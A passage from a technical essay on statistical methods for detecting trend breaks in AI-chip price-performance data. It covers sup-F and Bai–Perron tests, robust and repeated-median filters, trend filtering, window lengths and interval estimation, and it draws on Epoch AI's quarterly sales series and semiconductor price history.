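That probability is far too small, because the errors of consecutive quarters aren't independent. As a rough correction, we can treat the twelve quarters as equivalent to eight independent ones, which raises the probability of the same reduction in squared error to about 0.01. Treating them as equivalent to only six raises it to 0.10.

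### Searching for the date

If the date is unknown, the analyst calculates F for every candidate date and takes the largest value, called sup-F. The search has to leave out dates near either end, where one of the lines would have too few points. *A statistical analysis of time trends in atmospheric ethane* trims 10% of the record from each end and warns that the test has no validity without trimming. In a twelve-quarter record, 10% is about one quarter, and one point can't determine a line. Requiring at least three quarters on each side leaves seven candidate dates:

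| Last quarter before the break | F |
|---|---|
| Q3 2023 | 11.7 |
| Q4 2023 | 19.7 |
| Q1 2024 | 28.8 |
| Q2 2024 | 28.5 |
| Q3 2024 | 35.4 |
| Q4 2024 | 15.0 |
| Q1 2025 | 5.2 |

The F statistic exceeds the ordinary 5% critical value of 4.5 at all seven dates, but the series doesn't have seven breaks. A single change of slope makes two lines fit better than one wherever the data are split, so a significant F at a chosen date is poor evidence that the slope changed on that date.

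Using the ordinary critical value after a search also produces false positives, because each test has a 5% chance of one and the search picks the strongest result. In the simplest case, an analyst tests a flat series of twelve independent values with known scatter for a level jump at the same seven dates. At least one test gives a false positive about 20% of the time. The rate would be higher if neighbouring tests didn't share most of their data. In a long record, with the first and last 15% of dates excluded from the search, the rate is roughly 40%.

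The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of dates tested. With seven dates, the largest F needs a p-value below 0.007, which raises the critical value from 4.5 to 9.8. This is stricter than necessary, but it keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5% however strongly the tests overlap. The largest F in the table is well above 9.8.

A bootstrap can correct for both the search over break dates and correlated errors. The analyst fits a single line, changes the signs of the residuals at random and adds them back to the line, which produces an artificial series with no break. Repeating the search on a thousand such series shows how large sup-F gets by chance. To preserve the correlation between neighbouring residuals, the analyst has to flip or keep the signs of a whole block together. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*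 uses ten-month blocks.

Twelve quarters are too few for this bootstrap. Blocks of three quarters give four blocks, and so sixteen patterns of signs. Reversing every sign in a pattern leaves F unchanged, so there are at most eight distinct values of F, and the p-value can't be lower than one in eight.

Analysts often state a break date without its uncertainty. The ethane paper calculates intervals for its break dates, and their widths vary widely. For a station in the Swiss Alps with 2,935 daily measurements, the interval for the date of the slope change is about 1.4 years wide. For one in New Zealand with 2,550 measurements, it runs from 1996 to 2008, more than half of the record. Since the stations have similar numbers of measurements, the difference must come from the size of the change and the noise around it. The old and new trend lines are still close together just after a bend, so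 moving the bend by a few months hardly changes the fit.

### How many breaks

Econometricians Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the search to several breaks. Their procedure first tests whether the record has any breaks, without assuming how many. If the test finds any, the analyst splits the record at the best date, searches each part for another break, and stops when the next one isn't significant.

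The alternative is to fit models with different numbers of breaks and penalise each extra parameter. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is n × ln(S/n) + p × ln n, where S is the sum of squared residuals and p counts the coefficients and break dates. The corrected Akaike criterion (AICc) has a penalty that grows steeply as the number of parameters approaches the number of points. For both, the lowest value is best. These are the results for the twelve quarters:

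| Model | Parameters | Squared error removed | BIC | AICc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2 | – | −42 | −38 |
| Parabola | 3 | 78% | −58 | −52 |
| One bend, mid-2024 | 4 | 88% | −62 | −52 |
| Two separate lines, split after Q3 2024 | 5 | 90% | −62 | −46 |
| Two bends, mid-2024 and mid-2025 | 6 | 97% | −75 | −48 |

Both criteria rule out the single straight line, but they rank the alternatives differently. The two-bend model scores best on BIC by a wide margin. On AICc, the one-bend model and the parabola are almost tied for best, with the two-bend model behind. Neither criterion accounts for the correlation between quarters, and ignoring it makes extra breaks look better than they are.

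The disagreement matters for a forecast. With one bend, the new, faster growth continues to the end of the record. With two, growth is about 7% a year until mid-2024, about 140% for roughly a year, and about 12% after that. This is close to a jump in level, spread over a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. But the 12% is estimated from only two quarters, and a trimmed search would have excluded a segment that short.

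### A smooth curve looks like a break

All of these tests take a straight line as the alternative to a break, and the real alternative may be a curve. For a long, evenly spaced parabola without scatter, splitting the record after a share s of its length leaves

s⁵ + (1 − s)⁵

of the squared error around a single line. A split in the middle leaves one sixteenth. Even the worst split that 15% trimming allows removes more than half of the error, although nothing happened on that date or any other.

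*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* proves that break tests reject smooth curves, including curves gentler than parabolas, such as t × log t. The proof relies on the fact that, for these curves, a split removes at least some fixed share of the squared error, however long the record. F is therefore roughly proportional to the number of points and grows without limit. When the trend is straight, the share shrinks towards zero as the record gets longer, and F stays bounded.

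The estimated date then means little. For a parabola, the best split is always the middle of the record, so it moves when the analyst adds older data or waits for newer data. The date of a sharp break should stay the same. Checking whether the date moves is useful on a long series, but with only twelve quarters of data, even a parabola's date would move by only a quarter or two.

To support a claim that price-performance growth has accelerated, it is enough to add one curvature term to the linear trend and test whether its coefficient is positive. This doesn't require a break test or a search for a date. Claiming that growth accelerated suddenly, or because of a particular chip, requires further evidence, such as sales records showing when buyers switched.

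Even the weaker claim can depend on the data and controls used, as research on global warming shows. One analysis of global temperatures through 2023 found no detectable acceleration in warming since the 1970s, while another with data through 2024 found acceleration with over 98% confidence. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* tested directly for curvature in five temperature datasets from 1970 to 2025. Acceleration was significant in all five after controlling for El Niño and the solar cycle, but in only three without those controls. Chip generations add a similar cycle to the price-performance trend, and an analyst with data from only one generation can't separate that cycle from a lasting acceleration.

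Estimating the shape of the curve from the data doesn't help much either. In the paper, estimating the curve's exponent along with its size made the standard errors on the curvature several times larger, even with 672 monthly values. The paper also quotes a warning that a parabola is useful in testing for acceleration but poor for estimating the current rate.

### Tests that resist wrong prices

Because the Chow and sup-F tests square the residuals, a few badly wrong prices can look like a break. Zhang and Li (2016), in *Robust bent line regression*, used ranks instead of squares. They multiply each residual by a score, √12 × (R / (n + 1) − 0.5), where R is its rank from lowest to highest among the n residuals, and choose the line that minimizes the sum of these products. A point's influence then depends on its rank rather than its distance from the line.

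Their method starts from a guess at the date, estimates how far the bend should move, refits, and repeats until the date stops changing, rather than trying every date. A separate test checks whether there is a bend at all. It fits one straight line and, for each candidate date, adds up the ranks of the residuals, weighted by their distance from that date. A large total at any date is evidence of a bend.

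Zhang and Li built a least-squares version of this test for comparison. They simulated 1,000 series of 200 points each, with no bend, so a test at the 5% level should wrongly find a bend in about 5% of them.

| Errors | False positives, least squares | False positives, ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| Heavy-tailed (t distribution, 3 degrees of freedom) | 29.8% | 3.7% |
| Normal, with 10% from an extremely heavy-tailed distribution | 49.7% | 2.7% |

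When 10% of the errors are wild, which is plausible for a price database, the least-squares test reports a bend about half the time even if there is none. The rank test found a real, moderate bend in 91–92% of series with normal errors, but in only 60–63% of series with wild errors.

Outliers also shift the estimated break date, or the equivalent breakpoint when the data aren't ordered by time. In a dataset on gravel carried by a stream, transport speeds up above a certain flow, and two extreme points raised the least-squares estimate of that flow from 1.5 to 1.8 cubic metres per second. The main reservation about using the method on chip data is that it allows only one bend and assumes independent errors. A pricing error that lasts several quarters would still look like a break.

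When the slope changes in the middle of a record, the pairwise slopes used by Theil–Sen cluster around the old rate and the new one. Their median falls between the two clusters, where a small change in the data can move it a long way. Instead of taking the median, Wright and Paterson (2025), in *An Innovative Algorithm For Robust, Interactive, Piecewise-Linear Data Exploration*, find the most common slope among the lines through each point, group points that tend to share the same lines, and fit a line to each group.

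Their evidence for the method is thin, since they tried it on small synthetic datasets and give no false-positive rates. They report that it finds more lines as noise increases, some of which are chance alignments.

The method also doesn't require the points in a group to be neighbours in time. In one example, pay appears to fall with experience across a company, although it rises within each of three grades of staff. On chip data, the method might well put NVIDIA's and Google's chips on separate lines even if no growth rate had changed. An analyst could therefore use it to explore a dataset before deciding what to test, and might find that an apparent break is really a change in the mix of products.

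*Detecting linear trend changes and point anomalies in data sequences* (Maeng and Fryzlewicz, 2019) describes an algorithm that builds segments from the bottom up, starting with the smallest possible pieces of the series. For three evenly spaced neighbouring points, it measures the departure from a straight line as y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃, which is zero if they lie on one. The algorithm merges the straightest pieces first, then merges the results into longer pieces. It finally keeps only the departures above a threshold, which mark the breaks. The procedure can find slope changes and level jumps, and it can also find outliers because a segment can be a single point.

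The first step can be done by hand. In the logarithms of the twelve quarterly figures, the largest values of y₁ − 2y₂ + y₃ in absolute terms are 0.18, centred on the third quarter of 2024, and −0.13, centred on the third quarter of 2025. All the others are within 0.06 of zero. The series turned up sharply and then flattened, as in the model with two bends.

It is harder to tell whether the flattening is real. Maeng and Fryzlewicz note that detecting a small change of slope takes a long stretch of data on both sides, while an outlier only has to be large. The evidence for the second bend depends on the final quarter, so the apparent bend could also be one unusual value. Maeng and Fryzlewicz's theory assumes independent normal errors, and neither chip prices nor quarterly averages meet that assumption.

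### Semiconductor prices since the 1990s

The price-performance trend for computer chips had a well-documented break long before AI chips existed. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 30% a year from 1988 to 1994, 63% a year from 1994 to 2001 and 40% a year from 2001 to 2004. Performance per dollar therefore grew by about 43%, 170% and 67% a year. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, asked whether these swings were more than random variation and whether they reflected changes in technology.

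They couldn't rule out that shocks to the price level were permanent. With permanent shocks, a trend line fitted to the levels can show breaks that aren't there, so they applied Bai and Perron's tests to the quarterly changes in log prices. The tests detect a jump in the average quarterly change, which corresponds to a change in the slope of log prices.

The 72 quarters of microprocessor data showed breaks in 1994 and 2001, both significant at the 5% level. Memory chips had a break in 1995 at the same level, but a second, in 2001, was significant only at the 10% level, probably because booms and gluts make memory prices erratic. An index of all semiconductors, with 30 annual values, showed only one break, in 1995, at the 10% level.

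For the AI chip series, the same approach gives a p-value of about 0.005 for the difference in average quarterly growth before and after the third quarter of 2024, compared with 0.0001 from the Chow test on the levels. Multiplying by the six dates that a search would cover raises the 0.005 to about 0.03. The change still looks real, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

A break in prices can come from a change in markups as well as a change in technology. Aizcorbe and colleagues split price into production cost and the maker's markup, and found that markups accounted for a considerable part of both swings. Part of the first break was technological, because in the 1990s the industry also began to introduce new manufacturing processes every two years instead of every three. No similar change occurred in 2001. The two-year cycle continued, and Intel's production cost per transistor for its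 leading chips fell steadily, by about 35% a year, from 1995 to 2005.

By the early 2010s, microprocessors had almost stopped getting cheaper in the official US price index. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2018) reports that the index fell by 38% a year from 2005 to 2007, 11% a year from 2007 to 2011 and 3% a year from 2011 to early 2015. A break test would surely have rejected a constant rate of decline. Economists disagreed over whether the price-performance of chips was really improving more slowly or the index was mismeasuring it.

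*How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2018) attributes the apparent slowdown in price declines to the way the index was constructed. Statisticians often use a matched-model method, which tracks the price of the same chip over time. This works if old chips get cheaper when better ones arrive. But Intel's posted prices became much less likely to fall during a chip's life, so the method showed almost no change even when each new chip was better value than the last. According to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*, this change came after 2006, and an alternative index based on measured performance kept falling rapidly.

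Flamm found a slowdown in products where Intel's price lists can't be the cause. Japan's price index for memory chips fell by 29% a year from 2005 to 2011, then by 14% a year to 2016. Quality-adjusted prices for contract chipmaking fell by 16% in 2005 but by only 8% in 2010. Intel introduced a new manufacturing process every two years until 2014, but the interval was then approaching four years. Flamm also built an index that adjusts Intel's prices for each chip's characteristics, and its rate of decline had also slowed to low single digits by 2010–2014. This index is weaker evidence because it uses the posted prices that Byrne and colleagues distrust.

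The memory and contract-manufacturing data strongly suggest that at least some of the slowdown was real, though much of the microprocessor slowdown may have been an artefact. An analyst using only the official index could have dated the break precisely without knowing that a change in Intel's pricing had helped cause it.

### Temporary price shocks

A shortage or a surge in demand can raise prices for a year or two and then pass. It isn't a structural break, but it can look like one while it lasts, and it can distort the slope afterwards. Suppose a shock lowers price-performance by h doublings for w years, and its midpoint comes after a share s of a record T years long. With evenly spaced data, it changes the least-squares slope by

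−12 × h × w × (s − 1/2) / T²

doublings a year. A shock in the middle of the record has no effect on the slope, and one near the end has the most.

The cryptocurrency boom of 2017 raised street prices for GPUs but hardly changed the trend AI Impacts found. The price of computing would take about 17 years (95% interval 16.3 to 18.1) to fall tenfold at the rate for 2011 to early 2020, and about 16 years at the rate for 2011 to 2016. Price-performance grew 14.5% a year over the longer period and 15.5% a year over the shorter one.

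The formula suggests why it was so small. If prices had been 50% higher for one year, three-quarters of the way through a nine-year record, the slope would have fallen by only about 0.02 doublings a year. The same shock in the last year of a three-year record would lower it by 0.26. A true growth rate of 49% a year would then be estimated as 24%.

An analyst who knows when a shock began and ended can leave those months out, or give them their own term in the equation, and report the slope with and without this adjustment. When the shock is still under way, the series alone can't show whether prices will come back down. Plotting performance and price separately helps distinguish a shortage, which raises prices but leaves chip specifications unchanged, from an engineering slowdown, which would appear in the specifications. Aizcorbe and colleagues apply similar reasoning to price itself, splitting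 it into markup and cost.

### Whether to split a short series

The best argument for splitting the period is that the error margin around a single rate can be badly misleading. Emberson estimated that AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of the same analysis, gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for that rate. When Epoch AI later split the period, both of its estimates, about 6-fold for 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since, fell outside that interval.

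 An interval of this kind measures the scatter around the assumed line and leaves out any doubt about whether one line is the right shape. (The comparison is approximate, because the later estimates cover a different period and count only additions to capacity.)

Splitting the series at that point also had a justification that didn't depend on the fit. The surge in 2023 followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and NVIDIA's H100 had just become available to meet the demand. Epoch AI saw some evidence of a further slowdown after 2024 but did not split the series again, because the evidence wasn't statistically significant and a lull between chip generations could have produced it.

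A longer record makes it easier to decide whether a trend has changed. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* reports strong evidence that growth in the computing used to train the largest models slowed at some point in the previous decade, but notes that other descriptions of the data are possible.

A short segment gives a very imprecise slope, which is the argument against splitting. In the earlier example of 20 chips spread evenly over ten years, with a scatter of one doubling, a single line estimates the slope with a standard error of 0.074 doublings a year. If the slope changed halfway through, a line that bends at the correct date estimates the recent slope with a standard error of about 0.165, and two separate lines give a standard error of about 0.21.

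The single line is more precise, but it misses half of the change. The bent line estimates the recent slope better on average only if the true change is larger than about 0.3 doublings a year, for example from 41% growth a year to 74%. If the change is smaller, ignoring it adds less error than the noise from estimating it.

A significance test reliably detects only much larger changes. Even with the date of the break known in advance, a test at the 5% level would detect a rise in annual growth from 41% to 74% only about 15% of the time. Growth would have to reach about 160% a year for the test to detect the change 80% of the time. With data on individual chips, failing to find a break is therefore very weak evidence that growth has been constant. A forecaster who waits for a significant result will often keep using a single straight trend line long after a bent one would have given better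 forecasts.

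## Following the trend as new chips arrive

When an analyst fits a line to all the data, each new chip affects the estimate less than the last, because there are more old chips to outweigh it. Using a moving window keeps the estimate responsive. The analyst fits the line only to the most recent data and, when a new chip arrives, adds it, drops the oldest and refits.

The formulas for a slope change in data without scatter then apply to the window instead of the whole record. In a window of L years, least squares moves gradually to the new slope and reaches it after L years. Theil–Sen starts to move after 0.29 × L years and reaches the new slope after 0.71 × L years, while the repeated median switches after 0.5 × L years. The delay no longer depends on how long the old trend lasted.

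### Speed against noise

A short window responds sooner to a change, but its slope is noisier and it takes fewer bad points to distort it. With nine points, for example, Theil–Sen can tolerate two bad ones, which leave 21 of the 36 pairs good, but not three, which leave only 15. The repeated median can tolerate three.

| Points in window | Years covered | Bad points survived, Theil–Sen | Bad points survived, repeated median | Standard error of least-squares slope |
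|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.26 |
| 15 | 7 | 4 | 6 | 0.12 |

The years and standard errors assume two chips a year, scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of one doubling. The standard errors are in doublings per year. If the true slope is 0.5 doublings per year, or 41% annual growth, an estimate from five chips that is off by one standard error would show either a 9% annual decline or 119% annual growth. Tripling the number of chips cuts the standard error by a factor of more than five.

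The repeated median is even noisier. *Robust Time Series Filters* (Fried, Schettlinger and Borowski, 2025), the manual for a software package, lists a simulated slope variance of 0.138 for the repeated median with five points, compared with 0.1 for least squares, which gives the repeated median an efficiency of 72%.

Epoch AI's twelve quarters of chip sales show what the extra resistance costs. This table gives the annual growth rate from windows of five and nine quarters, to the nearest 5%:

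| Window ends | Least squares, 5 quarters | Repeated median, 5 quarters | Least squares, 9 quarters | Repeated median, 9 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 20% | 20% | – | – |
| Q4 2024 | 40% | 20% | – | – |
| Q1 2025 | 70% | 70% | 30% | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 110% | 130% | 50% | 20% |
| Q3 2025 | 120% | 130% | 65% | 65% |
| Q4 2025 | 85% | 100% | 75% | 90% |

After a real change in trend, a repeated median misses as many good quarters as the number of bad ones its window can tolerate. A five-point window can tolerate one bad quarter, and here it missed exactly one Blackwell quarter, the last of 2024. A nine-point window can tolerate three, and it missed three.

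Even the short windows were slow to reflect the end of the surge. Price-performance rose only 2.5% in the last quarter of 2025, but the five-quarter windows still gave annual growth of 85% and 100%.

### The repeated median filter

Most of the research on moving windows comes from intensive care, where monitors take readings up to once a second. Davies, Fried and Gather (2002), in *Robust signal extraction for on-line monitoring data*, noted that a running median, which simply takes the median of the values in each window, works well until the data have a substantial trend. They therefore fitted lines instead. The repeated median filter does this in four steps:

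1. Take the latest n values of log price-performance.
2. Calculate their repeated-median slope, b.
3. Move every point along that slope to the current date, which gives yᵢ + b × (t_now − tᵢ), and take the median of the results as the current level.
4. When a new value arrives, drop the oldest and repeat.

An analyst describing the past can estimate the level at the centre of the window instead of its end. This uses data from both sides of each date but delays each estimate by half a window. A forecaster needs the level at the end, where the fitted line is most likely to overshoot. At the end of 2025, the five-quarter repeated median puts price-performance at 2.70 on Epoch AI's scale, 16% above the actual 2.32, because the line extends a surge that had already levelled off.

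*Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems* (Borowski, Siebig and colleagues, 2011) describes a simple remedy. If the estimated level lies outside the range of the most recent observations, the analyst replaces it with the nearest end of that range. For the chip series, this would lower the level to 2.32 but leave the slope at 100% a year, so a forecast would start at the right level and still rise too fast.

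**Trimming** adds a second fit. Bernholt and colleagues first fit a repeated median line and compute the median absolute residual, rescaled to match a standard deviation. They then drop every point more than twice this value from the line and fit a new line to the rest, using least squares or another repeated median.

The least-squares version recovers much of the precision that the repeated median loses. For uncorrelated normal noise around a constant level, its level estimate was 76% as efficient as a plain average with a cutoff of two units, and 92% as efficient with a cutoff of three. But a tiny revision to one value can push it across the cutoff and change the estimate abruptly. Trimming helps mainly when jumps are large compared with the noise.

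Using two windows of different widths makes the filter quicker. The analyst fits the first line to a short inner window, then uses it to decide which points in a longer outer window to keep. A variant that needs less computation takes the slope from the inner window and the level from the outer one. In simulations with 61 points and an inner window of 21, these versions stayed much closer to the old level than the plain filter did as a jump entered the window, but they performed poorly once about six of the 21 inner points were bad. Ten bad points in the same place did not affect the filters that used all 61 points for the first fit.

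As a rule of thumb, Bernholt and colleagues recommend an inner window at least three or four times as long as the longest run of bad values. A wrong price for NVIDIA's GB300 would already affect three consecutive quarterly values in the sales series, so the inner window would need 9 to 12 quarters, and the whole series has only 12.

**Weights** let recent points count for more. Fried and colleagues give the oldest point in the window a weight of 1, the next a weight of 2, and so on up to n for the newest, and use weighted medians at every step. Errors in the newest values then do more damage, so the window has to be longer to survive the same number of them:

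| Consecutive bad points to survive | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points needed, repeated median | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Points needed, weighted repeated median | 5 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 19 | 22 |

The weighted filter can use this longer window without responding later to changes in the trend, and the additional data make its estimates more precise. It also fits a curved trend better, because the oldest points have less influence on the fitted line.

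### Letting the data set the window

Any fixed window is too short when the trend is steady and too long just after a break. The slope comparing adaptive repeated median, or SCARM, changes the length as it goes. Borowski, Rudak and colleagues (2014), in *On- and Offline Detection of Structural Breaks in Thermal Spraying Processes*, explain how it works. At each new observation, the program splits the window into the newest r points and all the older ones, fits a repeated median slope to each part, and calculates

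T = (slope of newer part − slope of older part) / standard error of the difference

The standard error requires a noise estimate that a trend or a break won't inflate. The method takes groups of three neighbouring points and measures how far each middle point lies from the average of the other two. A steady trend doesn't affect this distance, and a single break affects very few of the groups. The noise estimate is the median distance multiplied by a constant.

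If T is small, the window grows by one point with each new observation, up to a maximum. If T exceeds a critical value, the program cuts the window to roughly the newest r/3 points, which probably all come from after the change. It doesn't test again until the window has grown back to at least 2r points.

With r = 30 and a 0.1% significance level, the test ran for an average of about 1,900 observations with normal noise before raising a false alarm. When 10% of the errors had ten times the spread, it ran for about 5,400. Outliers inflate the noise estimate, which makes false alarms rarer but presumably also makes real changes harder to detect. The test usually detects a real change after r/4 to 3r/4 observations, or about 8 to 23 here.

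Borowski and colleagues also tested SCARM on an industrial process with breaks at known times. Engineers sprayed metal coatings in four runs of about 15 minutes each and recorded four measurements every second. Seven minutes into each run, they imitated a different malfunction. The test flagged every break that the malfunctions caused, along with about 20 false ones in 14,052 observations.

This performance depends on having far more data than is available for chips. At r = 30, SCARM needs 60 points before its first test, and Del Sozzo and colleagues could price only 68 chips from an 18-year period. Even at r = 5, the lowest value the software accepts, the first test on Epoch AI's quarterly series would have come in the second quarter of 2025. That was the third quarter with Blackwell sales, and a plot would have shown the surge by then.

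### Which filters did best on patient data

Fried and colleagues gave the plain repeated median a window of 11 points and the weighted one 18, to suit the medical rule of five deviant readings. They then simulated 2,000 windows for each case, adding a jump of 10, 20 or 100 times the noise to a growing number of the newest points. A perfect filter would stay at the old level for up to four shifted points and move to the new level at the fifth.

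Both repeated medians came close. Four shifted points biased least absolute deviations more, and it overshot the new level for a while after the fifth. An M-estimator, a common compromise between least squares and least absolute deviations, was the most precise on clean data but blurred the jump. Least median of squares had the least bias, but its estimates varied so much that the researchers considered it unreliable for automatic use. They judged that the weighted repeated median gave the best results on one patient's blood pressure.

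*Online signal extraction by robust linear regression* (Gather, Schettlinger and Fried, 2004) compared four methods for estimating the current level without delay. According to a later review by Schettlinger and colleagues, the methods fell into two pairs. Least trimmed squares, which ignores the largest squared errors, behaved almost exactly like least median of squares, which responded late to jumps and overshot. The repeated median and deepest regression were steadier and also hardly differed from each other. The repeated median was faster to compute than deepest regression, which matters for data that arrive every second but not for chips.

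The best choice depended on the kind of disturbance and on whether the analyst could wait:

| Situation | Recommended filter |
|---|---|
| Looking back, many outliers, no abrupt changes | Plain repeated median |
| Looking back, many jumps and trend changes | Hybrid repeated median |
| Looking back, some of both | Two windows with trimming |
| Current level, isolated outliers and jumps | Weighted repeated median |
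| Current level, several runs of outliers close together | Plain repeated median |

The hybrid filter fits one repeated median line to the points before a date and another to the points after it. It extends both lines to that date and takes the median of the two predictions and the actual value. It preserves corners and jumps almost exactly but removes less noise. It also needs data from both sides of the date, so it doesn't work for the newest chip.

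These recommendations come from the statisticians who developed most of the filters, and the examples from real patients cover only a few selected series. The simulations are better evidence because the true signal is known and the comparisons include standard methods from other groups.

### Trend filtering

Trend filtering fits the whole series at once and lets the slope change anywhere, at a price. The classic version, the Hodrick–Prescott filter, chooses a trend value τₜ for each date t to minimise

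½ Σ (yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ (τₜ₋₁ − 2τₜ + τₜ₊₁)²

The first sum penalises distance from the data. The second penalises changes of slope, since the expression in brackets is zero when three neighbouring trend values lie on a line. The analyst sets λ, which serves the same purpose as the window length. When λ is zero, the trend reproduces the data, and when λ is very large, the trend becomes the least-squares line.

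Because the filter squares the bends, it penalises one sharp corner more than several gentle ones that add up to the same change in slope, so it spreads a sudden change over many dates. A variant called ℓ1 trend filtering penalises the absolute size of each bend instead. This makes most of the bends exactly zero and leaves straight segments joined at a few corners, much like the bent-line model.

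Both versions still square the distances from the data, so a badly wrong price can bend the trend. *RobustTrend* replaces the squares with the Huber loss, which squares small errors but makes the penalty for large ones grow only in proportion to their size. It also adds a penalty on changes of level:

Σ g(yₜ − τₜ) + λ₁ Σ |τₜ₊₁ − τₜ| + λ₂ Σ |τₜ₋₁ − 2τₜ + τₜ₊₁|

where g is the Huber loss. The level penalty helps the trend follow a sudden jump without rounding it off.

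The paper tested ten filters on a synthetic series of 1,000 points that contained a smooth wave, a triangular wave and a square wave, each with an amplitude of 1. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and turned between 1% and 20% of the points into spikes or dips of size 2. These are the mean squared errors of six of the filters with 5% outliers:

| Filter | Whole series | At and beside nine change points |
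|---|---|---|
| RobustTrend | 0.0054 | 0.086 |
| Total variation (penalises level changes only) | 0.0223 | 0.110 |
| Repeated median | 0.0117 | 0.138 |
| ℓ1 trend filter | 0.0170 | 0.140 |
| Hodrick–Prescott | 0.0209 | 0.146 |
| Robfilter (moving window with outlier replacement) | 0.0109 | 0.190 |

Every filter did far worse near the change points, where RobustTrend's error was 16 times its overall error. Robfilter came second over the whole series but had the largest squared error of the ten filters near the changes. A likely reason is that a rule for replacing outliers also replaces the first correct values after a jump.

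The Huber loss accounts for much of RobustTrend's advantage. Adding only this loss to the ℓ1 filter cut the error over the whole series from 0.0170 to 0.0097. With 1% outliers, however, robfilter had a slightly smaller squared error than RobustTrend.

On a real series from Yahoo with one abrupt change, the ℓ1 filter and robfilter lagged and the repeated median overshot, while RobustTrend followed the change. The evidence near breaks comes from this series and 27 synthetic points. Jumps in the square wave probably caused much of the synthetic error, so the synthetic test is less informative about changes in growth rate.

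The level penalty also lowers the estimated growth of any series that keeps rising, even if the data are perfect, because the sum of the level changes equals the total rise. Suppose that λ₂ is large enough to force a straight line, and that all errors are small enough for the Huber loss to square them. With twelve quarters of data, the penalty then lowers the slope by λ₁/13 per quarter. If the series is in natural logarithms, a λ₁ of 0.1 would reduce annual growth from 49% to about 44%. An analyst can avoid this by subtracting a preliminary trend line before fitting and adding it back afterwards, or by leaving out the level penalty.

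### Window lengths for chips

The counts of bad points and the trade-off between resistance and delay carry over directly from patient monitoring to hardware. The tuned settings don't, because they are designed for thousands of evenly spaced readings, whereas chip series have dozens of points that arrive in clusters.

Chips are released in clusters, so it is risky to define a window by the number of chips. The latest nine chips might all belong to one generation, and their slope would then mostly reflect differences between products. It is safer to set the window in years and check how many generations it contains.

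Unevenly spaced data is also the least studied case. Fried and colleagues proved that their counts for the weighted repeated median hold for any spacing of the dates, but they recommended the filter for such data only tentatively and did not settle how to choose the window. According to the 2025 software manual, nobody has fully investigated this case yet.

A simple model helps with the choice. Suppose that price-performance rises by the same factor with each generation and stays flat in between. A least-squares window that covers k generation intervals then gives between 1 − 1/k² and 1 + 1/(2k²) times the true slope, depending on where the steps fall. The table applies this to true growth of 41% a year, with a new generation every two years:

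| Window, in generations | Window, in years | Range of estimated growth | Years until the estimate reflects half of a slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0–68% | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 30–48% | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 36–44% | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 38–43% | 4 |

A one-generation window is useless for estimating the trend because the result depends almost entirely on the timing of a single launch. Three generations, or about six years at NVIDIA's recent pace, is a reasonable default. Two generations, or four years, is the shortest window worth reporting, and its estimate is best shown beside the three-generation estimate as an early sign of change. If chipmakers started releasing a new generation every year, three years would cover three generations, but the analyst would still need enough separately priced chips to average out the scatter.

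Neither window protects against an error that affects a whole generation, such as using list prices for one generation and negotiated prices for the others. For such errors, each generation counts as a single point, so the repeated median needs four generations to tolerate one bad one, and Theil–Sen needs five. That requires eight and ten years of data, respectively. Checking the prices is quicker than waiting for a window that long to reflect a change in the trend.

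Epoch AI's sales-weighted series is too short for any of these windows. Its twelve quarters contain one major change of chip generation, so dropping the oldest quarters only makes the estimate depend more on Blackwell. The analyst should keep the whole series until it covers at least one more generation.

The case for using a window of two or three generations rests on the staircase model and on counting bad points. None of the filter comparisons used chip prices, and the model leaves out the scatter between chips. The microprocessor prices that Aizcorbe and colleagues studied would make a good test because they cover 72 quarters and include breaks in 1994 and 2001. An analyst could estimate the trend with windows of several lengths, then compare how soon the breaks showed up in each estimate and how well each predicted prices in the following years.

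## Stating the uncertainty and projecting forward

Epoch AI estimates growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Other methods applied to the same twelve quarters give intervals of 14% to 73% or wider. The intervals differ because the methods rely on different assumptions about the noise.

If the same trend produced many datasets, each with different random noise, 90% of the 90% confidence intervals computed from them would contain the true growth rate. This holds only if the noise meets the method's assumptions, which it usually doesn't in chip data.

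### What a published interval covers

The textbook standard error of a least-squares slope assumes independent errors with equal variance. Robust standard errors drop the second assumption. The usual version lets each point contribute its own squared residual e²:

SE² = Σ (tᵢ − t̄)² eᵢ² / (Σ (tᵢ − t̄)²)²

This helps when, say, old prices are less reliable than new ones. It doesn't help when errors are related to each other.

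Del Sozzo and colleagues convert the slope's robust standard error with the delta method, which treats a curved formula as straight near the estimate. If the slope b has standard error SE, the standard error is e^b × SE for annual growth and (0.693 / b²) × SE for the doubling time.

The delta method works well only when the slope is estimated precisely. For a slope of 0.34 with a standard error of 0.115, it gives a 90% interval of 14% to 67% for annual growth, while converting the ends of the slope's interval gives 16% to 70%. For the doubling time, the delta method gives 0.9 to 3.2 years, while converting the ends gives 1.3 to 4.6 years. Converting the ends is safer. If the slope's interval includes zero, the doubling time has no upper limit.

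Epoch AI used bootstrap resampling instead. In the simplest form of this method, the analyst draws twelve quarters at random from the twelve available, with repeats allowed, refits the line, and does this thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 90% of the slopes. Epoch AI doesn't say which form it used, but the textbook formula gives 36% to 64% for the same data. This is close to Epoch AI's interval, which suggests that its bootstrap also treated the quarters as independent.

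The correlation between one quarter's residual around the fitted line and the next is about 0.65. The textbook interval assumes the residuals are independent, and allowing for this correlation widens it to roughly 29% to 72%.

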